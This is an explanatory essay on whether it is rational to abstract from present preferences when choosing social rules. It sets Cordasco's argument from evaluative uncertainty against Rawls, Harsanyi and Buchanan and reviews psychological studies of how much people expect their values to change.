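# Can it be rational to set aside present preferences when choosing social institutions?

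## What does it mean to set aside present preferences when choosing rules?

Social contract theorists judge a society's basic rules by whether the people who live under them could agree to them. Much of their disagreement is about whether those people should negotiate on the basis of everything they now want or only some of it. The familiar reason for setting some preferences aside is moral, that fair terms should not depend on who happens to be rich or in the majority. A less familiar reason is self-interest. People change while rules stay in place, so someone who chooses a lasting rule to suit her present tastes may spend decades under it after her tastes have changed.

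Carlo Ludovico Cordasco argued in a 2019 doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, *The Spontaneous Order and Preferences for Flexibility*, that people who are unsure what they will want later have reason to abstract from what they want now. Abstracting from a preference means giving it less weight, or none, when choosing rules, though the person still has the preference and knows it. In a 2026 article in *Economics and Philosophy*, *Abstraction as Flexibility*, Cordasco rebuilt the argument, claiming that rational people have reason to abstract from some of their salient preferences when they bargain over institutions. Salient preferences are the ones that matter most to a person now on the issue being decided.

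A dispute over land use, a type of case Cordasco's article also discusses, illustrates this. Ana owns a house in an old neighbourhood and wants the place left as it is, with its low roofs and big trees. Ben rents nearby, pays more than he can afford, and wants the town to allow blocks of flats. They and everyone else in town have to settle the zoning code, which governs what anyone may build and where. Ana could later want blocks of flats too, so that her children can afford homes, the local shops have enough neighbours to keep them going, or she can move to a small flat when the stairs get hard. Ben could later want the neighbourhood left as it is, after ten years on a quiet street or beside a park he has grown fond of.

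### Choosing rules and choosing under rules

In *The Reason of Rules*, the economists Brennan and Buchanan (1985) distinguish two levels of choice. At the constitutional level people choose the rules, and at the post-constitutional level they pursue their interests within them. "Constitutional" is meant broadly enough to include rules such as a town's zoning code. The town makes a constitutional choice when it decides whether the code should allow four-storey buildings on corner plots, and a post-constitutional one when it decides on a builder's application to put up such a building.

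Ana can reasonably approach the application and the code differently. She can judge the application by what she wants now, because it concerns one building and an answer is due this month. The code covers every plot in town, including plots nobody has yet thought of building on, and repealing it could take years of hearings and votes. The two decisions differ in generality as much as in duration, since the building may stand for a century. In choosing the code, Ana at forty-five is in effect choosing for herself at sixty-five. She knows a fair amount about what her circumstances will be then, but rather less about what she will care about.

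This is why Cordasco denies in the thesis that agreement on institutions is a one-shot game that ends once the parties have signed. People's goals keep changing, partly because moral innovation presents them with new ways of life and technology gives them more to pursue, so terms that once let them cooperate may stop working.

The thesis includes an Italian case of rules lagging behind what people want. In 2006 Piergiorgio Welby, a poet and painter with muscular dystrophy who depended on a ventilator, sent the Italian president a video letter asking for his ventilation and artificial feeding to be ended under sedation. A poll that year found that 64% of voters favoured some form of euthanasia. By 2017 the figure was 74%, but Italy still had no law regulating assisted suicide when Cordasco finished the thesis in 2019. The polls are weak evidence that individuals changed their minds, because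 some of the shift could come from younger voters replacing older ones. They are better evidence that a legal position can outlast majority support for it by many years.

### Three things Ana may not know

Suppose Ana hesitates over the code. Her hesitation could have any of three sources, and it matters which, because each would give her a different reason.

She may not know what place, wealth or power she will have under the rules. This is positional uncertainty. In fifteen years she might still own the house, or a divorce might have left her looking for a room to rent, and her tastes could be the same in either case. Social contract theorists have mostly worked with this kind of uncertainty. An essay from Liberty Fund (2013) contrasts John Rawls, whose parties reason behind a veil that hides their individual features, with James Buchanan, who used no formal veil and relied on uncertainty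 about future circumstances.

Now suppose that Ana's position is secure. She will own the same house, with the mortgage paid off. She can still wonder whether she will care about rooflines. Not knowing what one will value later is called evaluative uncertainty. Ana's evaluative outlook may change. This outlook consists of the values, projects and priorities by which she judges what is worth having or doing at a given time.

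Textbook models of rational choice make little room for this doubt. They deal with uncertainty about facts but assume that values stay fixed, as London and Mohseni (2025) observe in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. In these models, Ana may be unsure how a new block would affect traffic, but not how much she minds traffic. Economists can relax this assumption with an approach that goes back to a 1979 paper by David Kreps. They use the term "menu" for a set of options from which a person will choose later. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, explains that a person uncertain about her future taste weakly prefers menus with extra alternatives. This means she never ranks the longer menu below the shorter one, though she may be indifferent between them. Cordasco's 2026 article takes this preference for flexibility from Kreps and applies it to institutions.

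Ana's third possible doubt is moral. She may be certain that she will always love the old street and still wonder whether loving it entitles her to keep other people out. This is moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which moral view is correct. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney, 2017) distinguishes it from uncertainty about morally relevant facts, such as the consequences of an action. Ana could know exactly how many families the new flats would house, and how the flats would affect her property's value, without knowing whether she owes those families anything.

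Evaluative uncertainty is easy to confuse with moral uncertainty, partly because philosophers use the first term in more than one way. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, use it for uncertainty about values or reasons, which includes Ana's moral doubt. Cordasco uses it more narrowly, for uncertainty about what one will care about in the future. At sixty-five, Ana will know whether she still cares about rooflines, at least if she is honest with herself. Reaching that age won't settle in the same way whether residents have a right to exclude newcomers, because she could grow more confident about the answer while becoming more mistaken.

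### A reason of self-interest

An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves an end one already has. Ana wants a quiet street, and the planning committee meets on Tuesday, so she has an instrumental reason to attend. She has this reason even if she isn't convinced that quiet streets are good in themselves.

Cordasco's case for abstraction is instrumental in this sense. It is also prudential, a word that tends to mislead people outside philosophy. Brown explains in *A Plea for Prudence* that philosophers typically use "prudence" to mean a standpoint for evaluating things, rather than cautiousness. Here that standpoint is a person's own good over the course of her life, so a prudential reason can favour a gamble.

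A neighbour might tell Ana that Ben's need for a home matters as much as her attachment to the street, and that she ought to look for terms she could defend to anyone in town. That is a moral demand to be impartial. The neighbour might instead point out that Ana could want one of those flats herself at seventy, and that a code forbidding them will forbid them to her as well. This appeals only to Ana's own interests, but over more years than she had been considering.

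If Ana cares nothing for Ben, the moral demand may not move her, though it might still be correct, and the prudential reason is as strong as before. If instead there is no chance that she will ever want what the code forbids, the prudential reason disappears and the moral demand is unaffected. So although both could lead Ana to support the same code, they persuade different people and stop applying under different conditions.

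Self-interest here includes a person's unselfish ends. Ana's hope that her children will be able to live nearby is one of her own ends, so a prudential argument can draw on it. But the argument may not assume that she already gives equal weight to everybody's interests.

Ana needs to set aside her present preferences only when choosing the rules. Once the town has a code, she can oppose the application for the corner plot as hard as the code permits.

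### Why social contract theorists want such a reason

Theories of the social contract tend to start from one of two places, and each has a characteristic trouble.

Rawls, Thomas Nagel and Brian Barry start, in different ways, from an impersonal standpoint, excluding whatever would let people argue for their own advantage. T. M. Scanlon lets people know exactly who they are, but supposes that they already want principles that nobody could reasonably reject. These approaches allow more definite conclusions and secure a kind of fairness. If Ana cannot appeal to her house or Ben to his rent, they have much less to disagree about, and neither can tailor the code to a private advantage.

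A philosopher might show Ana that she would have accepted the flats if she had reasoned without knowing that she owned a house. But she does know it, so why should the conclusion bind her? Ronald Dworkin argued in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is not a pale version of a real one, but "no contract at all". Scanlon's approach runs into difficulty sooner, because it is meant for people who want to justify themselves to others, and Ana may not be one of them.

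The other approach starts from people as they are. David Gauthier, Robert Sugden, Ken Binmore and Gerald Gaus disagree about a great deal, but all look for rules that people with different aims have their own reasons to accept. This largely removes the gap between agreeing to a rule and complying with it, because the considerations that lead Ana to accept a rule continue to guide her afterwards.

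There may be no terms that everyone would accept. Suppose the town has to decide how many new flats the code will permit each year. Ana would rather go on fighting than accept more than ten, and Ben would rather go on fighting than accept fewer than forty, so no number is acceptable to both. Bargaining theorists would say that the bargaining set, the terms that every party prefers to no deal, is empty. Gaus himself conceded that justification to everyone sometimes fails. When the bargaining set isn't empty, power helps determine which terms the parties settle on. If Ben would accept as few as five flats, any number from five to ten is possible, but if Ana can wait for years and Ben's lease runs out in June, the number will probably end up near five.

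A theorist who abstracts from people's actual preferences may arrive at rules that those people have no reason of their own to accept, but keeping all of their preferences may leave them unable to agree. Cordasco proposes abstracting a little, for reasons that Ana and Ben already have. If this works, more rules will be acceptable to both, and each will still act on reasons of their own.

In the thesis, Cordasco developed this idea from the economist F. A. Hayek's theory of spontaneous order, which holds that planners cannot write fine-grained rules for a complex society because only individuals know their own preferences and circumstances. Hayek concluded that institutions should leave each person a large protected sphere of action, secured by rights to life, liberty and property. Cordasco added that individuals do not fully know their own preferences and circumstances either, but discover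 them as they live. This gives them a reason of their own to agree to a large protected sphere. The 2026 article recommends rules that preserve options which may become salient later, together with higher-level rules on how new options arise and how people assess and revise them.

### The argument in four premises

In the first person, the argument runs as follows.

1. My evaluative outlook may change while the rules are in force.
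2. What I will value later counts for me now.
3. Keeping options open costs me less than the expected lock-in loss. (The lock-in loss is what I lose if the rules hold me to an option I no longer value; to get the expected loss, multiply it by the chance of that happening.)
4. Other people reason in the same way, so there are rules that we can all accept.

I therefore have an instrumental reason to give some of my salient preferences less weight, or none, when I choose rules, and to join others in choosing rules that keep options open.

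The premises differ in kind. The first is a claim about human psychology and how long rules last. In Ana's case, it means that her feelings about flats could change before the town next rewrites its code.

The second premise is the philosophical claim that the preferences Ana expects to have later give her reasons now. Without it, she could accept that she will want a flat at seventy and still think this has no more bearing on what she should do today than a stranger's wishes.

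The third is a comparison of drawbacks. Keeping options open means that Ana has to put up with some building that she dislikes now, while Ben has to accept less building than he wants, or slower building, when he needs somewhere to live this year. Each of them weighs that against the chance of later being disadvantaged by a rule they had pushed for themselves.

These three premises involve only one person, so taken alone they are advice to an individual and would apply just as well to someone choosing a career. The fourth turns that advice into a social contract argument. In the example of the annual number of flats, suppose that Ana, allowing for what she may come to want, would now accept up to thirty-five a year, provided that the permission lapses unless the town renews it. Ben, making the same allowance, would accept as few as twenty-five if the code also protected some of the older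 streets. Before, no number was acceptable to both. With both provisos in the code, they would both accept any number from twenty-five to thirty-five, though Ana would still prefer twenty-five and Ben thirty-five. Cordasco calls this convergence, in the deliberately modest sense that there is at least one set of rules every party accepts.

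## How does this differ from Rawls's veil of ignorance?

The best-known way of setting preferences aside is the veil of ignorance. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing who they are in it. The veil hides people's values as well as their social positions, so Cordasco's argument does not differ from Rawls's simply because it depends on doubt about values. Two other devices help to identify the difference: John Harsanyi's, in which a person has an equal chance of being anyone, and the veil of uncertainty that Brennan and Buchanan described.

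### Choosing without knowing who one is

Rawls calls the imagined situation the original position and the people in it the parties. They do not know their class, talents, generation or conception of the good, which means the ends, loyalties and beliefs that give a person's life its direction. They do know general facts about economics, psychology and how institutions work. Rawls stipulates this ignorance, which no real person has ever had, because a man who knew he was rich might propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, while a man who knew he was poor might propose the opposite. Rawls thinks neither fact should count. Anyone can enter the original position at any time by arguing within these limits.

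Rawls's parties cannot bargain, because none of them can tell which terms would favour her. An argument that convinces one of them convinces them all, so Rawls can treat the choice as a single person's. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, calls this a contract of consensus. In a contract of compromise, people with conflicting interests trade concessions, as Ana and Ben do if they settle on thirty flats a year. Cordasco's argument may bring their demands closer together, but they still have to bargain.

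Rawls likens the parties' reasoning to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. He thinks this is a poor rule for most decisions but a sensible one here, because the parties have no basis for estimating probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and the options they reject could have intolerable outcomes.

The people behind Rawls's veil settle on two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the vote. The second allows inequalities of wealth and authority only if they attach to positions open to all on fair terms and are to the greatest benefit of the worst off. The first principle has priority, so nobody may trade away a basic liberty to make the country richer.

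### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi, an economist, had proposed a different exercise in two papers of the 1950s. An impartial observer ranks social arrangements on the supposition that she is equally likely to turn out to be any member of society, with that person's circumstances and tastes. Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, traces the disagreement with Rawls to decision theory. Harsanyi relies on Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no information to favour one over another. In a society of *n* people the observer has a chance of 1/*n* of being each of them. If *u*₁ is the first person's utility under some set of rules, *u*₂ the second's, and so on, her expected utility is

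(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*

This is the society's average utility, so an observer who wants to do as well as she can for herself will choose as an average utilitarian would.

Maximin and expected value can favor very different choices, as an example adapted from Rawls shows. Under one set of rules, the worse position yields 0 and the better one 100. Under another, the worse yields 0.01 and the better 1. With equal chances of either position, the first set is worth 50 and the second about 0.5, yet maximin picks the second because its worse position yields 0.01 more. Rawls concedes that following maximin becomes irrational somewhere along a series of such cases. He replies that they do not arise in real societies, because where liberties are equal and positions open, large gains at the top tend to bring gains at the bottom. Much of the case for maximin depends on this empirical claim.

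Rawls also objects that the parties have no evidence for the equal probabilities. His other objection bears more closely on changing values. Someone who reasons her way to average utility has to value each life by the aims of the person living it, so she has no aims of her own to help her decide what sort of person she wants to be. Rawls calls such choosers "bare-persons". His own parties have definite ends to protect, although they do not know what those ends are.

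A similar difficulty can arise within one life. If Ana values each of her possible futures purely by the tastes she would have in it, she becomes something like a bare person spread over time. Cordasco avoids this by counting only futures she can already place under one of her broader values, such as devotion or service. In this respect his chooser is closer to Rawls's than to Harsanyi's.

### Uncertainty that people really have

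Brennan and Buchanan wanted a device that did not require people to "shift moral gears". The people choosing rules in their account know who they are, and are uncertain how a rule will affect them only because rules are general and lasting. A dairy farmer will oppose a cut in the support price of milk because he can see what it would cost him. He might still favour a general rule against political interference in any price, because he cannot easily work out whether he would gain or lose by it overall.

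According to a 2010 Econlib blog post, Buchanan's standard example is the rules of liability for accidents. A driver knows a great deal about herself, but not whether she will one day injure someone or be injured. She doesn't have to pretend to know less than she does. Even a king can take part as a king, asking which rules he expects to do well under.

The person choosing the rules looks after her own interests and is strongly averse to disaster. Brennan and Buchanan imagine a rule that would pick one citizen at random and let that citizen imprison anyone for any length of time. Everyone would have the same chance of becoming the dictator, but Brennan and Buchanan think almost everyone would reject the rule because the possible losses far outweigh the expected gains. Their exercise is meant to establish legitimacy. A set of rules is legitimate if it could have resulted from general agreement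 among those who live under it.

They thought their veil would coincide with Rawls's in the limiting case, where rules are so general and durable that nobody can guess how they would affect her. They preferred to speak of uncertainty rather than ignorance because the way a proposal is drafted can change how uncertain people are about its effects on them.

Cordasco's device is closest to this one. In both, the chooser is actually uncertain and considers only her own interests, but in Cordasco's she is uncertain about her future values rather than her position.

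| | Original position (Rawls) | Impartial observer (Harsanyi) | Veil of uncertainty (Brennan and Buchanan) | Evaluative uncertainty (Cordasco) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | One's position, talents, generation and conception of the good | Which member of society one will be, with what tastes | How general, lasting rules will affect one's interests | What one will value while the rules last |
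| Real or stipulated | Stipulated | Stipulated | Real, though a theorist may exaggerate it | Real |
| Whose lives are at stake | Anyone's | Anyone's, with equal probability | One's own, in various positions | One's own, with various values |
| Decision rule | Maximin, because of special features of the choice | Highest expected utility, which equals the average | Own advantage, avoiding disasters | Keep options open if that costs less than the expected lock-in loss |
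| What the result justifies | Principles of justice | Average utility as the standard for society | The legitimacy of rules that people could all agree to | Each person's own reason to accept rules that keep options open |

### Should there be a state religion?

Suppose Ana's country is considering a law to make its largest church the state religion. Taxes would pay for the church, state schools would teach its doctrine, and only members could hold high office. Eighty per cent of the population are members, including Ana, who is devout.

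Rawls's parties refuse to gamble with their religious freedom. They do not know whether they have religious convictions or, if they do, whether the majority shares them. Rawls argues that even if they thought they probably belonged to the majority, gambling on it would show that they did not take such convictions seriously. A believer regards her religious obligations as absolutely binding and would not give up the freedom to honour them for a higher income. Rawls concludes that the state may not favour any religion or penalise anyone for belonging to one or to none.

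Harsanyi's observer has to calculate whether the law raises average utility. If each member of the church gains one unit of utility from the law and each non-member loses *x* units, average utility rises when 0.8 is greater than 0.2*x*, that is, when *x* is less than 4. She votes against the law if exclusion from office and from the schools' version of the truth hurts each outsider more than four times as much as establishment pleases each insider, and otherwise votes for it. A utilitarian can reply that in practice the calculation always favours religious liberty. Rawls answers that parties who believed this would lose nothing by guaranteeing the liberty outright, and that without the guarantee they could lose a great deal if the calculation went wrong.

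On Buchanan's approach, the answer depends on the country and on how the law is worded. A law that names Ana's church is not very general. If four-fifths of the population have belonged to that church for centuries, she can be fairly sure that she will gain. But suppose a country has four churches of similar size, and the law gives the schools and offices to whichever is largest at each census. Then everyone would have to think about birth rates, migration and conversions, and most people would have a reason to vote no.

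Under evaluative uncertainty, Ana has to ask whether she will still belong to her church, and its size hardly matters. Suppose she thinks there is a one in ten chance that she will lose or change her faith. If *L* is what she would then lose under the law, and *k* is what she gives up now by leaving the state neutral, she has reason to oppose the law when 0.1 × *L* is greater than *k*, meaning that the later loss is more than ten times the present sacrifice. If she is certain she will keep her faith, she has no such reason. She might even think that public institutions ought to help her avoid losing it.

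Only Rawls's parties refuse regardless of the numbers. The drawback is that, unlike Ana, they do not know they are devout when they refuse.

### Rawls's parties do not know their values either

Rawls comes closest to the argument from evaluative uncertainty when he discusses religion. In the revised text of *A Theory of Justice*, he gives the parties a "highest-order interest" in how institutions shape all their other interests, including the fundamental ones. The parties see themselves as "beings who can revise and alter their final ends", not as inevitably tied to the ends they have at any given time, and their first priority is to preserve their liberty to make such changes.

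Rawls (1981) developed the point in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, which later became the eighth lecture of his *Political Liberalism*. He offers three grounds for liberty of conscience. In the first, he treats people's convictions as firmly held and non-negotiable, so the parties must protect them whatever they turn out to be. In the second, he treats convictions as revisable. Nothing guarantees that a person's present way of life is the most rational one for her, so she needs the freedom to examine it, make mistakes and change it. The third ground is that reasoning one's way to a conception of the good can itself be part of a good life, since a person may want her beliefs to be her own as well as true.

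The second ground closely matches Cordasco's first premise. Rawls also says the parties want to secure free choice of occupation, partly because it lets people act on a decision to change their ends. For the basic liberties, then, the two arguments support much the same institutions, and it is a misreading of Rawls to say that he overlooked the worry about changing values.

The main remaining difference is why people have an interest in being able to revise their ends. Rawls says that his case rests on a recognisably liberal conception of the person, not on "considerations of rational interests alone". He counts people as free because they have the capacity to revise their ends, whether or not they are likely to use it. Cordasco relies instead on a prediction that people's ends may change. If Ana is certain that she will stay in her church until she dies, that prediction gives her no reason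 to want a way out, but Rawls would still hold that a just society must provide one.

Rawls and Cordasco also differ in how much weight they give the interest. Rawls holds that no amount of public benefit can outweigh a basic liberty, whereas Cordasco holds that the value of the freedom to change depends on how much it matters to the chooser, so a large enough disadvantage will outweigh it. Cordasco's argument is broader in one way, since it covers changes that have nothing to do with better reasoning, such as Ben's growing fondness for a park. It also applies to matters on which Rawls's two principles give little guidance, such as the height of buildings on corner plots.

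### Can an imagined agreement bind anyone?

Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all." If someone signs a real contract and later finds that she misjudged her interests, her signature is still a strong reason to hold her to it, whereas the mere fact that she would have signed is not. In Dworkin's example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. It would hardly be fair for a court to make him sell at that price on Wednesday.

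Rawls anticipated the question of why anyone should care about an agreement that never took place. He answers that we accept the conditions built into the original position, or could come to accept them on reflection. He reaches these conditions by what he calls reflective equilibrium. One begins with firm convictions, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and with plausible conditions on a fair choice of principles. If the conditions yield principles that clash with the convictions, one revises either the conditions or the convictions, going back and forth until they fit.

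This answers Dworkin's objection by conceding most of it. The imagined agreement has no authority of its own, but it helps people work out what follows from ideas about fairness they already hold. Kis accordingly reads the veil as a test for people who are already motivated by a shared concern for freedom and equality and want to know what it requires of them. Someone without that concern has no reason to take the test. Rawls could accept this, since he was asking what justice is, not what would persuade Ana, but it means that his argument and Cordasco's don't really answer the same question.

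Cordasco's argument only partly avoids the objection. Ana's reason to keep options open is one she has now, knowing everything she knows. But she can have a reason to agree without agreeing, and if the town never votes on the code, the fact that she and Ben would both have done well to accept it does not by itself give either a claim on the other.

Michael Sandel raised a different objection in 1982. He argued that parties who have lost sight of their attachments, roles and conceptions of the good have no basis for a decision unless the theorist has slipped some values back in. Rawls's answer is a list of primary goods: basic liberties, opportunities, the powers that go with offices, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. The parties assume that they want more of these whatever else they want. Rawls admits that some people may turn out not to want more, perhaps for religious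 reasons, but points out that nobody would force them to take their share.

Kis argues that this is not enough. People with different ideals can accept the agreement only if the primary goods are neutral between those ideals, and he thinks they cannot be. A monk who declines his share of national income still has to live in a country that judges its institutions partly by how much income they bring to the poorest. By 1981 Rawls was openly basing his list of primary goods on a conception of the person "given in advance", which supports Sandel's suspicion that the parties choose by a particular set of values.

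Ana has less of this trouble because she keeps her values and only gives some of them less weight. But as she discounts more of them, she has less to base her choice on.

Rawls has the parties consider what he calls the strains of commitment, because even sound principles would be useless if people could not live by them. Since the agreement is final, each party must ask whether she could honour it in good faith even if the worst happened to her. Rawls uses this test against the principle of utility, which might require some people to accept worse prospects all their lives so that others could gain more.

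Cordasco objects that the parties can foresee only the strains that are visible when they choose. Someone who later converts or becomes a parent may find the agreed principles alien in a way no one could have predicted. Conversion seems a poor example, because liberty of conscience is just what a convert needs, and Rawls mentions conversions explicitly. The objection has more force for changes that basic liberties do not provide for. For example, a woman might come to care about an unspoiled coastline thirty years after her country agreed to let people build on it. The unspoiled coastline would be gone, even though her liberties were intact.

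### What happens when people learn their position

Unlike Rawls's imagined choosers, Buchanan's are real people, but his device needs them to remain uncertain about where they will stand. The philosophers Brian Kogelmann and Alexander Schaefer object that they do not. As people form confident expectations about their future positions, the reason that led them to agree weakens, and so does their reason to keep supporting what they agreed to. Once the dairy farmer has seen for a few years how free prices affect his income, he will want his subsidy back.

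*James Buchanan as Political Philosopher*, an essay in Liberty Matters, gives a case in which people know their position from the start. A rule that made it harder to fund present pensions from future taxes would divide the old from the young even before it was drafted, because everyone knows roughly how old they are.

Kogelmann also notes two ways to read Buchanan. He may be describing the uncertainty that people actually have, which may be too slight to produce agreement. Or he may be modelling them as more uncertain than they are, which again raises Dworkin's question of why people who know their prospects should accept what ignorant versions of themselves would choose. Brennan and Buchanan wrote that choosers may approach the veil but never fully reach it.

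Another criticism, which goes back at least to the political scientist Douglas Rae in 1975, is that requiring unanimity favours whatever rules already exist. If Ana's country has no state church, the minority can block one, but if it already has one, the church's members can block its abolition. The same people with the same convictions end up with opposite laws, depending on where they started. Brennan and Buchanan saw this danger in ordinary politics, where almost any starting point would survive a unanimity rule, and relied on uncertainty to make people more flexible when they choose constitutions. The two criticisms therefore reinforce each other, because as uncertainty fades, more of the existing rules become impossible to change by consent. Cordasco's device also begins from people's actual positions, and he does not claim that it removes inequalities of bargaining power.

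He claims that the uncertainty it depends on will last longer, so that Ana can still have a reason to keep the rules open even after she knows her profession, her likely pension and the value of her house.

That seems right about Ana, but it doesn't always hold. Cordasco concedes that evaluative uncertainty also shrinks with age. Older people tend to have fewer new projects ahead of them and less time to take them up, which weakens their own reason to support open rules. Some positional uncertainty lasts for life. At eighty, Ana still won't know whether she will be the victim of next year's accident or its cause. The two kinds of uncertainty are also often hard to separate. If illness leaves Ana unable to climb stairs, it changes her position first and, soon afterwards, her feelings about blocks with lifts.

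The argument can persuade Ana only if she believes that she may change. Whether people underestimate how much they will change is an empirical question. If they do, their evaluative uncertainty may be too small to influence them even when their values are about to shift. The claim that this uncertainty is more durable is most plausible for people in the middle of life whose circumstances have settled, and for rules about how to live, where knowing one's income does not settle much. Greater durability gives Cordasco an advantage over Buchanan but not over Rawls, because the ignorance in the original position is hypothetical and so does not wear off.

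### People whose lives one could never lead

Some religious communities, such as the Druze, do not accept converts. Suppose the law on the state church barred members of one such community from public office. Ana might lose her faith or adopt almost any other, but the ban would never apply to her, because she was not born into the community. Uncertainty about her future values therefore gives her no reason to oppose it. Neither does Buchanan's veil, since she knows she will never be a member.

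Ana would have a reason to oppose the law if it excluded everyone outside the state church, because she might leave that church one day. The closed community would then benefit from a protection she wanted for herself. But a legislator can remove that benefit by exempting people who leave the state church.

The parties in the original position would reject the clause even if it were drafted more narrowly. Rawls says that explicitly racist principles are irrational from that position, as well as unjust, because they could appeal only to people who knew that they held the favoured place. Harsanyi's observer must also give each member of the community the same weight as Ana, but she could still vote for the clause if the members were few enough and the majority enjoyed it enough.

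The same gap affects anyone who differs from the chooser in something that does not change, such as a disability from birth, and it also affects later generations. Rawls's parties do not know when they will live and must choose principles they could accept in any generation. Ana has a stake in the future beyond her lifetime through her children and any projects she hopes will outlast her. If she has a friend in the excluded community, she may well oppose the clause for that friend's sake, but neighbours who have no such friend do not share her reason.

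## How much do people's values change, and do they foresee it?

The first premise of Cordasco's argument is that a person's evaluative outlook may change while the rules are in force. Few people would deny this, but Ana has a reason to accept flats on her street only if the change is likely enough to prepare for. Psychologists who ask people about their past and future selves tend to conclude that people change more than they expect, but sociologists who interview the same adults over many years find that most of their attitudes barely change.

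### Expecting to stay the same

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) draws on surveys of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, nearly all reached through the website of a French television programme about happiness. About 80% were women. In the study of values, 2,717 people rated how important ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism, were to them. The researchers then randomly assigned them to fill in the questionnaire again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. They measured how far these ratings differed from the present ones, ignoring the direction, and compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older. For example, they compared how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds remembered changing since 30.

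People remembered more change than younger people predicted. Quoidbach and colleagues named this the end of history illusion, because people of every age seemed to think they had only recently become the people they would remain. The gap was widest for values, at 0.46 on a standardised scale where zero means that predictions matched memories. It was 0.19 for preferences, such as favourite music and hobbies, and 0.14 for personality. The gap for values narrowed with age but remained among people over 50.

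Another experiment, with 170 people, measured how much people would overpay to have their present tastes met in the future. Some said they would pay an average of $129 now to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay an average of $80 to see, the following week, the band that had been their favourite ten years before. The payments were hypothetical. Cordasco thinks people make roughly the same mistake when they insist on rules that suit them now.

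### Remembered change is not measured change

The obvious weakness is that these studies didn't follow anyone for ten years. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, wrote that the effect would be easier to believe with data on actual change. If 40-year-olds misremember what they valued at 30, they may report changes that never happened.

Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this with a separate American survey that had tested people's personalities twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the two sets of scores was 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. The changes people remembered implied a figure of 0.51, and the changes people predicted implied 0.65, so the memories looked accurate and people seemed to predict too little change. But the American survey used a different questionnaire, and the comparison did not cover values. People also never answer a questionnaire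 in quite the same way twice, so scores taken ten years apart will differ even for someone who hasn't changed, whereas someone who describes their present and their past or future self in one sitting can keep the answers consistent.

A subtler objection is that a person can predict no change without being mistaken. Suppose Ana rates tradition at six on a nine-point scale and thinks that in ten years she is equally likely to be at four or at eight. If a researcher wants a single number, her best answer is six. That counts as predicting no change, although she is certain that she will change. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made a related point about tastes, which Berreby reported on the website Big Think. Someone can expect to change a good deal over ten years and still be right to answer "probably the same" about each item on a list, such as her favourite food or music. In one follow-up,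 Quoidbach and colleagues avoided this difficulty by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed, and would change, as a person. The gap appeared again, though answers to such a general question reveal little about values.

Later researchers did follow the same people over time. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used an American survey in which 2,390 adults rated their lives from 0 to 10 on three occasions about nine years apart, and also predicted their future ratings. About 38% predicted the right amount of change, 36% too little and 26% too much. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people do not underestimate change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the survey and concluded that people do underestimate it. They pointed out that average satisfaction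 can stay level while individuals become more or less satisfied, and that the typical individual's rating changed more than she had predicted. The two results are compatible, since underestimating was more common than overestimating but most people did not do it. However, life satisfaction is not a value, and Ana could become much less happy with her life while caring about the same things.

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) is the closest thing to a direct test for values. It followed 155 American students for a year and another 203 for the four months around graduation. The students rated their values and personality at the start and predicted their later ratings. At the end they rated themselves again and tried to recall their original answers. Across all the measures, the students underestimated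 how much they would change by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. Looking back, they underestimated how much they had changed by about 0.5 of a standard deviation. Faulty memory therefore made change look smaller, not larger as Jarrett had feared.

Most of the error came from students whose scores on the values questionnaire fell, meaning that something had come to matter less to them. These students had mostly not foreseen the change. If this pattern is general, it helps Cordasco's argument, because this kind of change leads to lock-in losses. But some of the shortfall is probably noise. Molouki and colleagues found it on every measure except a ten-item personality scale, which was also steadier than their five-item scale when they gave both to people twice within two weeks.

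Not everyone expects to change less than they remember changing. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected their basic values to change less than they recalled, but Chinese participants expected about as much change as they recalled. Some people who expect little change may also be right. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years and would now stay much the same, which is close to what happens to those traits on average.

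The most recent large study, *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change in people generally between the ages of 15 and 90, and compared the answers with eight panel surveys covering 166,971 people. The Americans put personality traits among the most stable, but in the surveys average personality changed about as much as life satisfaction or self-esteem, and sometimes more. So there is fair evidence that people in Western countries underestimate some kinds of personal change. It is still unknown how much they underestimate changes in their values over decades.

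### Do adults change their minds for good?

A person who answers a survey question differently the second time may have changed her mind, or she may have been in an odd mood or misread the question. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, separated lasting changes from passing ones. They examined 183 questions about attitudes and habits from the General Social Survey, which interviewed groups of American adults three times at two-year intervals between 2006 and 2014. If someone's answer changes between the first and second interviews because of a mood or a misreading, her third answer is as likely to match the first as the second, but if she has changed her mind, it should match the second.

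One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of those changes had been temporary, about 129 people would have kept the new answer at the third interview by chance, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are the evidence of lasting change.

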